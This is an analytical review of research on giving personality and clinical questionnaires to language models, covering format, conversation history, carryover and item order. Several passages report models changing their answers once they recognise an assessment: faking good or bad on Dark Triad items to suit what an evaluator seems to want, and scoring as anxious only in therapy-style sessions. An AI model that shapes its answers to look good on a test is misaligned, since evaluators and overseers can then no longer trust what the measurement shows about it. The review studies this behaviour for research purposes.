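Their data are less consistent than their account suggests. Grok 4 Fast Beta scored the same for anxiety in both formats, but its score on an autism questionnaire rose from 15 to 40 out of 50 when it was given the full list. Gemini Pro scored higher for anxiety with the whole questionnaire, but its score fell from 65 to 53 out of 72 on a compulsivity scale and from 88 to 54 out of 100 on a dissociation scale. They also attribute both of Gemini's high whole-questionnaire anxiety scores to the Pro mode, although the table assigns one of them to Fast. The table gives only one score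 for each combination of model and format, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the test.

The left-hand column probably shows sequential administration, because "one question per turn" suggests a single conversation and the paper does not establish that each item had a fresh context. So this also isn't a clean comparison of separate-context and whole-inventory administration.

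In their experiment with open questions, the effect of removing the conversation history varied by model. On a question near the end, ChatGPT and Grok brought up noticeably more themes such as shame, constraint and fear of replacement when the earlier conversation was visible, a difference of 0.97 standard deviations for each. Gemini's answers changed little. This variation is easy to miss from the abstract, which reports that removing the history made little difference overall to how the models described themselves.

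The researchers used the therapy role with both formats, so it can't explain the difference by itself. But questions asked one per turn resemble a therapy session more than a complete questionnaire does, so ChatGPT may have answered them as an anxious client and the questionnaire as a chatbot completing a test. If so, the difference between the formats might disappear outside the therapy role.

### Recognition without healthier answers

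In the July revision, Khadangi and colleagues added an experiment that varied the interviewer's manner but not the questionnaire. They ran 100 sessions with versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. In each session, they asked thirteen open questions and two unrelated ones, gave the GAD-7 one item at a time, and then asked whether the model recognised the test.

| Interview style | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
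|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive therapy | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, with each answer restated in more balanced terms | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral interview | 0.04 | 0% |
| Interview that invited the model to say it has no feelings | 0.00 | 0% |

The models named the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, yet the average score ranged from 0 to 14. In the neutral interviews, the average was 0.04, or one point in total across 25 sessions. Recognition cannot explain these differences because it was the same in every style. However, the recognition question came after the seventh item, when the whole test was visible, so a model might have named the GAD-7 without having identified it when it answered the first item. All four styles used this order, so it is unlikely to account for a gap of 13 points.

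Scores in the neutral interviews were as low as ChatGPT's scores on the whole questionnaire in the first experiment, so giving items one at a time doesn't necessarily bring out symptoms. ChatGPT's drop from 12 to 0 therefore probably depended on the therapy role as well as the format. To check this, researchers would need to give the whole questionnaire in both warm and neutral interviews, but the new experiment gave items only one at a time.

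There are good reasons not to treat the high scores as evidence of a hidden, more honest self. In the first experiment, all three model families scored fairly low on neuroticism in a Big Five inventory. Anxiety is a large part of neuroticism, yet Gemini's anxiety scores reached the severe range. Gemini also said it would rather be useless than wrong, but the news site The Decoder objected that language models often struggle to admit they don't know something. Claude refused the client role altogether.

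### What the situation calls for

It's normal for a client to report problems in a therapy session, but reporting them in a job interview would look bad. If models produce answers that suit the situation, recognising a test will make their answers more flattering only where flattering answers are expected.

Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested this with the Dark Triad, three traits that people generally disapprove of: Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others), narcissism and psychopathy. They gave seven models about 1,000 short scenarios for each trait. Each scenario offered four responses, two of which indicated more of the trait. A model's score was the percentage of scenarios in which it chose one of those two.

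The baseline prompt said the answers were private and nobody would judge them. Another prompt said the assessment was part of selection for a job at a psychological treatment centre. It didn't tell the model to make a good impression, but most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism fell, and all seven models scored lower for psychopathy. A prompt about a court evaluation had smaller and less consistent effects. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3 scored slightly higher for psychopathy than at baseline.

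A further prompt described a senior leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees, and also said that the answers would be evaluated. This time, most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism went up. So when a model recognises an assessment, how its answers change depends partly on what the assessor seems to be looking for, which is not always what most people would approve of.

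Popa and colleagues found that the models responded more consistently to the hint that they should look good than to the hint that they should look ruthless. The models were able to produce the darker answers, since most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points when the prompt told them outright to project a ruthless profile. A limitation is that the job prompts both announced an evaluation and described a role. A prompt that only announced an evaluation would be closer to what a model can infer from a bare list of personality items.

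These results suggest a modified version of Salecha and colleagues' explanation. A bare list of Big Five items mentions no therapist or employer, so a model that recognises it has to rely on how people usually answer such tests, or on the helpful, pleasant character its developers trained it to have. Either would lead to high agreeableness and low neuroticism. No study has yet shown which matters more.

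### Measuring the pull towards approved answers directly

Researchers can also ask models for flattering answers and measure how far the scores move, instead of varying the number of items. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) argue that earlier studies of this bias mostly report overall shifts in scores, which makes it hard to separate a change in the trait from social desirability and other response habits. They tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model answered as 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles, once when told to be honest and once when told to make a very good impression.

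Each trait's result is the average change across the 50 personas divided by the standard deviation of those changes. If scores rose by 0.6 on average and the changes had a standard deviation of 0.3, the result would be 2. The result depends on how consistent the changes are as well as how large, so it isn't comparable with the human standard deviations in the earlier tables.

On ordinary rating scales, every model shifted in the approved direction on all five traits when instructed to impress. The models can therefore tell which answers people approve of, even when they are playing someone who would normally answer otherwise. Okada and colleagues then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. The statements in each pair described different traits but were about equally desirable, and the model had to choose the more accurate one. Someone choosing between being organised and being kind, for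 example, cannot just pick the nicer answer. In this format, the instruction to impress affected most models much less, though some still shifted noticeably.

Pairs gave this protection, but in the honest condition their scores matched the personas' intended profiles somewhat less well than scores from ratings did. The correlation was still at least 0.5 for most models. Part of the loss may be due to the smaller number of answers, since 60 statements give 60 ratings but only 30 choices.

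The pairs could also help explain GPT-4's shift in larger batches if a researcher presented them one at a time and then all together. If larger batches make answers more flattering, the trait scores should change little, because neither statement in a pair is much more flattering than the other. If larger batches make answers more definite, the model should express stronger preferences in both directions. Okada and colleagues didn't compare batch sizes, so this experiment remains to be done.

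### Does a single item still conceal the test?

Even when each item is given in a separate context, a model may be able to tell that it is taking a test, because the prompt often reveals it. For example, the Big Five Inventory instructions in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tell the model that it will read "a personality statement" and rate how well the statement describes it. The announcement that changed GPT-4's single-item scores was only slightly more specific.

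Removing the word "personality" would help only a little, because a sentence like "I see myself as someone who is talkative", followed by a scale from 1 to 5, still looks like a questionnaire item. The Big Five Inventory is decades old and widely reprinted, so models have probably been trained on its exact wording. A researcher could disguise an item as an ordinary question in a conversation, but that would change the question as well as its context.

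A model may also give a flattering answer without recognising a test, because some statements make the approved answer obvious. The same 25-model study notes in its item-writing rules that models uniformly disagree with statements in which they admit to doing something "unnecessarily", so it used softer wording, such as declining requests that others might consider acceptable. The very low scores for deference may be another example, since developers try to stop their models from simply agreeing with users, but this is only a guess without ratings of how desirable those items are.

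Even with one item at a time, GPT-4's scores leaned slightly in the socially desirable direction on every trait except extraversion, which was exactly neutral. The difference between its one-item and twenty-item scores therefore measures only the bias that the extra items add.

The 2026 studies of faking and of models' self-descriptions did not vary the number of items per prompt, so they don't show whether the effect that Salecha and colleagues found has grown or shrunk. If a new experiment on a current model found no difference between batch sizes of 1 and 20, the model might have no social desirability bias, or it might give equally flattering answers in both cases. Researchers could look for signs that the model recognizes the test by copying the context after a single answer and asking where the statement came from only in the copy, so that the question doesn't influence the scores.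 But the GAD-7 sessions show that recognition alone doesn't predict the answers, so researchers would also need to vary the desirability of the items or the stated purpose of the test.

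## How do a model's earlier answers shape its later ones?

Announcing a Big Five survey was enough to change GPT-4's answers to single items, but when it answered items in larger batches, its earlier ratings may also have influenced its later ones.

A language model tends to continue the patterns in the text it is given. If a conversation already contains forty statements, each followed by a rating, the model tends to give a forty-first rating that fits the earlier ones. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the pattern from its context while its weights stay the same. Developers often use it on purpose by putting a few worked examples in a prompt. In sequential administration, each answer the model gives becomes an example for all later items, so an early answer that came about by chance can influence the rest of the questionnaire.

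### Copying an option, copying agreement or inferring a character

A model can pick up different patterns from the same earlier answers. In option copying, it repeats the letter or number it chose before. In agreement copying, it repeats how strongly it agreed, even if a different letter or number now stands for that level of agreement. In character inference, it gives the answer that would suit the kind of person the earlier answers describe.

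Two items from Sandhan and colleagues show the difference. "You take charge" is forward-keyed for extraversion, and "You wait for others to lead the way" is reverse-keyed. If a model answers the first with (A) Very Accurate and the options keep their letters, option copying and agreement copying both predict (A) for the second, while character inference predicts (E) Very Inaccurate. A researcher can separate all three by changing the letters for the second item. If (A) becomes the neutral option, (C) Very Inaccurate and (D) Very Accurate, then option copying predicts (A), agreement copying predicts (D) and character inference predicts (C).

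| What carries over | Answer to "You wait for others to lead the way" | Item score | Average of the two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The option | (A) Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate | 3 | 4 |
| The level of agreement | (D) Very Accurate | 1 | 3 |
| The character | (C) Very Inaccurate | 5 | 5 |

Carryover from earlier answers can therefore make a personality profile flatter or more extreme. If the model copies its earlier agreement, its trait score moves to the midpoint and the copying shows up as response bias. If it instead infers a character from its earlier answers, it scores as very extraverted with no response bias. A second forward-keyed item, such as "You try to lead others", would not distinguish the two, because the model would answer Very Accurate in both cases.

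GPT-3, an early model, tended to copy answers from its prompt. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports tests in which GPT-3 labelled new texts after seeing a few labelled examples. It favoured labels that were frequent among the examples and labels near the end of the list. In one prompt, three quarters of the examples were positive but the last was negative, and GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the new texts negative. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, found that larger models and instruction-tuned ones, which have had further training to follow instructions, had a weaker bias towards the more frequent label.

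In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) filled the context of Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each followed by the answer that a certain persona would give. One persona was psychopathic, and another believed that life has no meaning. Llama rarely matched the persona's answers at the start, but with enough examples it matched them nearly always. Option copying can't explain this result, because the persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model that repeated one word would match the persona only half the time.

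The change followed an S-shaped curve. After N examples, the log-odds of the persona's answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the other answer) are roughly b + γN^(1−α). Here b is the starting point, γ is the strength of each example, and α controls how quickly further examples lose force. With the made-up values b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −4 + √N, and the model would give the persona's answer 2% of the time with no examples, 12% with 4, 50% with 16, 88% with 36 and 98% with 64. A fuller formula, which also covers direct changes to the model's internal state, predicted new data with an average correlation of 0.98.

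In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) examined the internal state of an instruction-tuned model in the same persona setting. As examples accumulated, that state changed much as the probability of a hypothesis changes with new evidence.

In the persona experiments, however, the researchers supplied the earlier answers, all of which fitted a character the model would not normally adopt. When a model answers an ordinary questionnaire, its earlier answers are close to what it would say anyway, so they are less likely to change its later ones.

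### The CAPE experiment

In their CAPE study, Sandhan and colleagues tested carryover by giving 120 personality items to seven models, both in separate contexts and in sequence. For each condition, they ran the questionnaire three times and compared the three sets of answers. The three baseline runs used identical prompts. In each of the other conditions, the runs differed in one respect: temperature, the wording of the options, the order of the options, the instructions or the wording of the items.

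Their simplest measure is the percentage of items with the same score in all three runs, so an item with scores of 4, 4 and 5 does not count. A model that chose options at random would reach 4%. Another measure is the average difference in points between two runs, which is 0.67 for scores of 4, 4 and 5. For the remaining two measures, the researchers fit a smooth curve with an uncertainty band to each run and calculate how much the three bands overlap. One uses the item scores in order and the other uses the five trait scores. They rescale every run to the same average and spread beforehand, so these two measures would not detect a run in which every score was one point higher.

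Each cell below gives the percentage of identical answers in separate contexts and then in sequence.

| Model | Temperature | Option wording | Option order | Instructions | Item wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 40.8 → 71.7 | 11.7 → 70.0 | 11.7 → 59.2 | 25.8 → 20.8 | 71.7 → 60.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 70.8 → 90.0 | 69.2 → 92.5 | 45.0 → 90.8 | 52.5 → 32.5 | 54.2 → 85.0 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 90.0 → 93.3 | 59.2 → 75.8 | 36.7 → 40.8 | 45.8 → 65.8 | 57.5 → 65.0 |
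| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 71.7 → 67.5 | 25.0 → 34.2 | 24.2 → 43.3 | 25.8 → 32.5 | 28.3 → 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.0 → 24.2 | 39.2 → 45.8 | 8.3 → 25.8 | 39.2 → 16.7 | 55.0 → 50.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.3 → 94.2 | 49.2 → 83.3 | 32.5 → 35.8 | 13.3 → 76.7 | 46.7 → 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 45.8 → 57.5 | 61.7 → 36.7 | 54.2 → 66.7 | 43.3 → 43.3 | 54.2 → 63.3 |

Models gave more identical answers in sequence than in separate contexts in 26 of these 35 comparisons, and fewer in 8. For GPT-4-Turbo, moving from separate contexts to a sequence raised the share of identical answers from 45.00% to 90.83% when the order of the options changed between runs, but lowered it from 52.50% to 32.50% when the instructions changed. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's heavy instruction tuning, which may make it react to small differences between instructions. In the baseline, where nothing changed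 between runs, every model gave at least 84% identical answers in separate contexts and at least 91% in sequence.

The other measures sometimes give different results from this one. When the item wording changed, Claude-3.5-Haiku's share of identical answers rose from 28.3% to 65.0%, but the overlap of its trait profiles fell from 83.2% to 66.2%. The rescaling might explain this, because it magnifies small differences when a model's five trait scores are close together.

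### Why agreement can rise or fall

Carryover can keep repeated runs similar if they start with the same answers, because their later answers can follow the same pattern. Runs that start differently can diverge as each builds on its own early answers.

If a model repeated its first answer for the rest of the questionnaire, and that first answer matched across three runs half the time, then either all or none of its answers would match in any set of three runs, with an average of 50%. If it instead answered each item independently, with the same 50% chance of a match, between 41% and 59% of its answers would match in nearly every set.

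Real models don't copy this strictly, but answers within one conversation still depend on one another, so 120 of them provide less evidence than 120 independent answers. Each figure in the table comes from only one set of three runs, so it is hard to know how much GPT-4-Turbo's gain and loss would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

Sandhan and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it responds. The share of its answers that were identical fell from 64.17% when items were given in separate contexts to 14.17% when they were given in sequence. For a smaller version, the share fell from 22.50% to 20.00%. The researchers report that the model sometimes tried to match its earlier answers, look for a pattern the user might expect, or go with the majority of its earlier answers. If so, earlier answers affected later ones differently from run to run, which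 would explain the drop. The researchers left DeepSeek-R1 out of their main results, although it may be a better guide than the others to current models that reason before they respond.

### Do the answers describe a coherent person?

A model can give nearly the same answers each time it takes a questionnaire and still contradict itself. In an appendix, CAPE examines 38 pairs of items with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models usually answered similar items alike, but they often failed to give opposite answers to opposite items.

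A model that agreed with everything would pass every similar pair and fail every opposite pair. The results therefore look more like agreement copying than character inference. But a general tendency to agree, present from the first item, would produce the same failures without any carryover. Testing the two items of each opposite pair both in separate contexts and in sequence would help separate these causes. If failures were more common in sequence, agreement copying would be the likely reason.

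CAPE can't show whether a model is repeating its earlier letter or its earlier level of agreement, because each letter kept its meaning when the researchers reordered the options. Option (A) always meant the strongest agreement, whether it was listed first or last.

### Keeping only the most recent answers

To study how the history affects later answers, Sandhan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the questionnaire with none of the earlier pairs, only the last one, only the last three, or all of them. They plotted the scores across the 120 items as smoothed curves. The curves came closer to the full-history curve as they kept more pairs. They conclude that the earlier pairs act as examples for in-context learning.

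Some of this convergence is inevitable, because a context that holds nearly all the earlier pairs is nearly the same as the full history, so the model should give similar answers. Comparing no pairs with a few is more informative because it shows how quickly the effect sets in. The test covers only one model, and the researchers present the curves as an illustration of the mechanism, not a measure of consistency.

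The test also removes the earlier items and answers together. GPT-3.5-Turbo might have changed its later answers because its context contained more of the questionnaire, as in the experiments on social desirability bias, rather than because of its own earlier answers. A control condition could keep the earlier items and delete the answers. If the scores stayed close to those with the full history, the earlier items would account for most of the change.

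### Two stable but different profiles

Sandhan and colleagues also compared each model's answer to an item in a separate context with its answer to the same item in sequence. The difference could range from −4 to 4, with either extreme meaning that the model switched from one end of the scale to the other. Differences were smallest for Gemini-1.5-Flash, followed by Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two GPT models also had the largest shifts in their trait profiles.

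GPT-4-Turbo's answers were identical across baseline runs 84% of the time when each item had a separate context and 93% of the time when the items were given in sequence. The two procedures still produced noticeably different profiles, so good agreement between runs doesn't show which profile describes the model better. The researchers recognised this problem and used fictional characters with known ratings to decide between the procedures.

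The researchers suggest that models which use context better shift more. Gemini was very sensitive to its earlier answers when the researchers changed them, so its small shift may not support this explanation.

### Replacing every earlier answer with the neutral option

In this test, the researchers kept the items in the conversation but replaced each of the model's answers with option (C), "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate". The models had previously chosen this option for 2 or 3 of the 120 items. With the false history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it entirely.

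This is CAPE's best evidence that earlier answers affect later ones separately from the items, because the items were the same in the real and false histories. It also explains how Gemini could shift so little in the earlier comparison. Even a model that follows its history closely will answer much the same if that history contains the answers it would have given anyway.

Sandhan and colleagues conclude that Gemini and Llama answer purely from the history, while the GPT models also draw on an intrinsic personality. The claim about the GPT models needs more evidence. They chose something other than (C) for 85 to 90 items, but the published charts show only how often they chose each option, not whether those answers matched the original ones. Item-by-item matches would suggest a stable tendency. If the models had instead switched to different options, the count of (C) answers would understate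 the influence of the false history.

The test also does not show what kind of carryover took place. A model would choose (C) whether it copied the earlier options or the earlier level of agreement. It could also choose (C) by inferring a character, because someone who has been neutral about everything so far will probably be neutral about the next item too.

Researchers would learn more from a false history written for a shy, passive character. It would contain "Very Inaccurate" for "You take charge" and "Very Accurate" for "You wait for others to lead the way", with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. If the model inferred the character from these answers, its extraversion score on new items would fall, whereas copying either extreme answer would have opposite effects on forward- and reverse-keyed items and leave the score near the midpoint. Bigelow and colleagues balanced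 yes and no answers for a similar reason.

### Evidence from 2026

All the models in CAPE's main experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a direct replication with current models. The closest recent experiment uses opinions about everyday things instead of personality items. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked 22 models pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, and changed only whether that answer was yes or no.

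Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models, was the only one in which an earlier yes made a second yes more likely for every pair of questions, as would happen if models simply copied the option they had chosen earlier. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, an earlier yes made a second yes less likely for more than half of the pairs. Some of these effects make sense, since someone who considers chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. The average change in the probability of a yes was between 6 and 22 percentage points in most models and 71 in Qwen3-0.6B.

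Carryover can depend on the persona in the prompt as well as the meaning of the questions. With the same questions, one version of Qwen3-4B moved towards its earlier answer in 12% of pairs when the prompt asked it to answer as an adult taking a survey, and in 81% when the prompt made it a helpful assistant. A finding about carryover under one persona may therefore not hold under another, which is a problem for studies that use many personas.

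Armstrong also traced the effect inside the models. The first answer changes the model's internal state along a direction that is largely the same across topics. Erasing this direction removed at least 83% of the effect in every model, whereas erasing a random direction left most of it. So this change seems fairly uniform, but its effect depends on the later question. The study used only two questions per conversation and no rating scales, so it's unclear whether the effect would grow, fade or reverse over 120 items.

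Two other 2026 studies suggest that the format still matters. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) gave 19 model configurations questions about healthcare dilemmas, both within one conversation and separately. The largest average difference was 0.39 points on a five-point scale, and no model moved in the same direction on every question. When the models had to allocate treatment between patients, they chose random allocation 83% of the time within a conversation and 64% when asked separately. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that simulated survey respondents were less consistent when the researchers split the questionnaire into 12 separate calls than when they sent it in one. Neither study used the same comparison as CAPE, so the size of CAPE's gains and losses in newer models remains unknown.

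### Is a questionnaire history realistic?

Sandhan and colleagues support their case for including a history with the example of a tutoring program whose developer has chosen its personality. A long exchange with a student might shift the program away from that personality, and a test that clears the context before every item would not detect the change.

The history in CAPE consists of up to 119 statements about the model, each followed by one of the same five options. This uniform format makes earlier answers easy to copy, and a tutoring session with a student is unlikely to contain anything like it. Sandhan and colleagues acknowledge that questionnaires may not represent real conversations and describe their study as a controlled first step.

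A questionnaire may also produce more carryover than most conversations because it stays on one subject. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) examined questions that appeared more than once across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model. The model answered some of them differently depending on the conversation, and this was generally more common when the conversation stayed on one topic.

The kind of conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how far the internal states of three models moved from their usual assistant character. All three drifted consistently in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with the philosophy of AI. In Llama 3.3 70B, writing tasks caused the least drift. A model that has been editing text may therefore differ from one that has been discussing its own consciousness, and neither conversation is much like the list of ratings that builds up during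 an inventory.

Questionnaires can miss changes that observers notice. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models simulating people rated themselves at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation. Their average self-ratings changed by no more than 0.20 points, but observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), by contrast, the simulated patients' questionnaire scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of the five models, even though nothing in the conversation was an obvious reason to report worse symptoms.

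Some evidence also suggests that questionnaires themselves create a pattern in models' answers. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared questionnaire scores with the probabilities that models assigned to different responses. Items that measure the same trait correlated in the questionnaires but not in the response probabilities. This finding supports the objection to CAPE, but it also applies to questionnaire items given in isolation.

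As CAPE argues, scores from isolated items may not hold later in a conversation. CAPE shows that scores can change after other questionnaire items, but not how a model would answer after an hour of tutoring. To test that, researchers can hold an ordinary conversation with the model, make a copy of it for each item, and ask one item at the end of each copy. The model then has a realistic history but sees no other items or ratings.

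*Stick to your Role!* (2024) used a similar approach for personal values. It had models play characters, simulated conversations on different topics, and then gave a values questionnaire. All the models were less stable across topics than people are. Sandhan and colleagues classify this method as context-independent because the same conversation precedes every question and earlier answers do not accumulate. This helps when measuring a conversation's effect, because carryover between items can't be mistaken for it. *PTCBENCH* (2026) also presents personality items individually, before and after scenarios such as a busy social event or the loss of a job, but it keeps a history in which older exchanges count for less.

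The main drawback is the extra computation. If each of 120 items gets its own copy of a 2,000-token conversation, the copies contain 240,000 tokens for a single profile. Caching reduces this computation because every copy begins with the same text.

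## Does the order of the items change the scores?

The order of the items can only matter when they share a context, so researchers can shuffle the items to measure what that context does. If the scores change by more than the model's ordinary variation, the surrounding items or answers must be responsible. Shuffling is also an easy way to check studies that are meant to give each item a separate context. If the order matters there, the software is probably leaving earlier text in the context window.

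A model can change its answers even when nothing else has changed, as GPT-4-Turbo did in CAPE's baseline runs. A researcher can separate this variation from the effect of order by repeating one order several times. Suppose a trait score has a standard deviation of 0.2 across repeats of one order and 0.3 across different orders. The standard deviation due to order is then √(0.3² − 0.2²), or about 0.22.

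### A model that sometimes repeats its last answer

The repetition rule that roughly fitted the Clinton and Gore poll also shows how order can affect a trait score. Suppose a model that sees each item alone agrees with item A with probability 0.9 and with item B with probability 0.5. When it sees both, it repeats its first answer 30% of the time and otherwise answers the second item as if it were alone. If B comes second, the probability of agreeing with B is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. If A comes second, the probability of agreeing with A is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78.

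To get a trait score, we count agreement with a forward-keyed item or disagreement with a reverse-keyed item as 1, then average the two items.

| | Separate contexts | A first | B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Agreement with B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Trait score if both items are forward-keyed | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Trait score if B is reverse-keyed | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

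If both items are forward-keyed, the score depends on the order, but the average over the two orders is 0.70, the same as the score from separate contexts. The average over all orders also matches the score from separate contexts for a longer list of forward-keyed items if the model sometimes repeats its previous answer. Items near the beginning have more influence than items near the end, but across all orders each item appears equally often in each position.

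If B is reverse-keyed, repetition pulls the score towards the midpoint, from 0.70 in separate contexts to 0.64 in either order. So a researcher who shuffles the items and finds no change in the trait score can't conclude that the shared context has no influence. They would see the drop only by comparing the score with the one from separate contexts.

Kang also works out what happens if a model repeats some answers more readily than others. Suppose it repeats a yes 40% of the time and a no 20% of the time. The two answers then differ in 31% of cases when A comes first and in 39% when B comes first. If it instead repeats both 30% of the time, they differ in 35% of cases in either order. A gap between the two orders could therefore help identify a model that mainly repeats yes answers.

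Real models may not follow this rule. In Armstrong's experiment with everyday opinions, an earlier yes often made a later yes less likely, which would reverse the changes in the table.

### The PERSIST experiment

The largest experiment on item order in personality questionnaires is PERSIST, which Tosato, Helbling and colleagues describe in their 2026 conference paper, *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. They gave models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the 27-item Short Dark Triad in 250 random orders, asking the items one after another in a single conversation. They set the temperature to 0 so that only the order varied.

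The abstract describes 25 open models with up to 685 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), but the methods section lists 29 models, including two proprietary Claude models. Six of the 29 took only reasoning tests. The main order experiment used the other 23, all open models, which range from 1 billion parameters to 405 billion (the largest version of Llama 3.1).

Tosato and colleagues conclude that reordering the items alone can cause large shifts in personality scores. Their preprint of August 2025 gave an average shift of 20% of the measurement scale, but they dropped this figure from the published conference paper. They also lowered their figure for the variation that remains in models with more than 400 billion parameters, from a standard deviation above 0.4 to one above 0.3.

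If a model answers 4 to an item in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth, its answers to that item have a standard deviation of 0.3. If it answers 5 in two of the ten orders, the standard deviation is 0.4.

The paper's main measure of variability applies to single items, and trait scores may vary less. If the eight items of a scale each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√8, or about 0.11. If all eight scores rise and fall together, the average also has a standard deviation of 0.3. Carryover through character inference would shift the item scores together, whereas changes from agreement copying would partly cancel in the average.

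Larger models varied less from order to order, but they also had more extreme trait scores, such as higher agreeableness and lower neuroticism. An answer already at 5 can only move down, so a model that answers near the ends of the scale has less room to vary. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of why larger models varied less. A researcher could check by comparing large and small models only on items that both answer similarly on average.

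The instability does not seem to come from asking language models questions about human life. The researchers rewrote those questions to suit a language model, for instance changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Answers to the adapted questionnaires varied about as much as answers to the originals.

Models that reasoned before answering generally varied more than the same or similar models without reasoning. The researchers suggest that a model produces different justifications in different runs and so reaches different answers. However, they ran this comparison at a temperature of 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0, so both order and chance could have changed the answers. It is unclear whether reasoning makes a model more sensitive to order or just more variable.

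### How history affects sensitivity to wording

PERSIST also compares answers with and without the conversation history. Shuffling the items has no effect without a history, so in that condition Tosato and colleagues reworded every item in 100 ways and measured how much the answers varied across the rewordings.

The 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters varied much more when they could see the history, while the four larger models varied less. A small model may change an early answer because of a trivial difference in wording, then give later answers that fit the changed one. A larger model might recognise that the earlier items describe the same traits and use them to decide how to answer a reworded item. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment measures only the variation.

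CAPE's results for rewording only partly fit this pattern. When Sandhan and colleagues reworded the items, Llama-3.1-8B was about as consistent whether or not it was given the conversation history, while the 70B and 405B Llama models were more consistent on nearly every measure when they were given it.

Still, the p-values below 0.001 overstate the evidence for a split by size. According to the preprint, the test of the larger models used 284 questions, 71 items for each of four models. Answers from one model are not independent of one another, so the result is mostly evidence about those four models. Going by the list of models, they are two versions of Llama 3.1 and two Qwen models, so they come from only two developers.

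The comparison also can't show whether any effect of history comes from helping the model recognise a test. With or without history, the preprint's prompts tell the model from the first item that it is "participating in a psychological evaluation". In the version with history, later turns also refer to "continuing the evaluation". The history can still reveal which traits the questionnaire measures. To isolate the effect of recognising a test, a researcher would have to run both versions again without the announcement.

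For the larger models, rewording the items caused more variation than reordering them. For the smaller ones, the published paper found no significant difference between the two. A researcher who shuffles the items but never rewords them may therefore underestimate how easily a large model's answers change.

### Items grouped by trait

Random orders usually mix the traits, but some questionnaires put all the items for one trait together. In the CAPE study, Sandhan and colleagues compared three ways to arrange 120 items: a random order, an order grouped by trait, and a rotation that takes one item from each of the five traits in turn. They tested four models and kept the conversation history between items.

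GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo had stable trait profiles in all three arrangements. The profiles of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted, most of all when the items were grouped by trait. The researchers present the results only as charts, so it is hard to say how many points a trait moved.

The two models sensitive to item order, Gemini and Llama, are also the ones that switched entirely to the neutral option when the researchers replaced their earlier answers with it. This makes sense, because a model that relies heavily on its earlier answers should be more sensitive to their order. Run-to-run agreement is a poor guide to this sensitivity. Gemini and Llama gave identical answers every time they took the questionnaire in one fixed order, while the two GPT models varied slightly.

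Grouping items by trait could have a larger effect if a model's most recent answers influence its next answer the most. In a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, which has 24 items per trait, grouping puts the last extraversion item directly after the 23 others, while rotation puts four items about other traits between it and the previous extraversion item. Grouping would therefore give the model more chance to continue the pattern of its earlier answers about a trait.

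Grouping also changes which trait comes first and which comes last, so a single grouped order cannot separate the effect of grouping from the effect of position. Rotating the groups would separate the two. If extraversion scores were the same whether its group came first or last, but different in a mixed order, grouping would be the likely cause.

Sandhan and colleagues consider the two GPT models more like people in this respect, since average scores on human personality inventories depend little on item order. But a model's trait averages could also stay stable if many of its individual answers changed and those changes canceled out within each trait.

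### Small average effects and large differences between orders

Salecha and colleagues found much the same flattering shift whether or not they shuffled the items. This is consistent with PERSIST, because an average over many trials can stay the same while the scores from individual orders differ a lot. In the repetition example with two forward-keyed items, a researcher who randomises the order gets an average of 0.70, the same as one who uses separate contexts, but a researcher who gives the questionnaire once gets either 0.76 or 0.64, depending on the order.

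*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* found a similar pattern in a survey experiment that asked models about nearby and distant affordable housing in random order.

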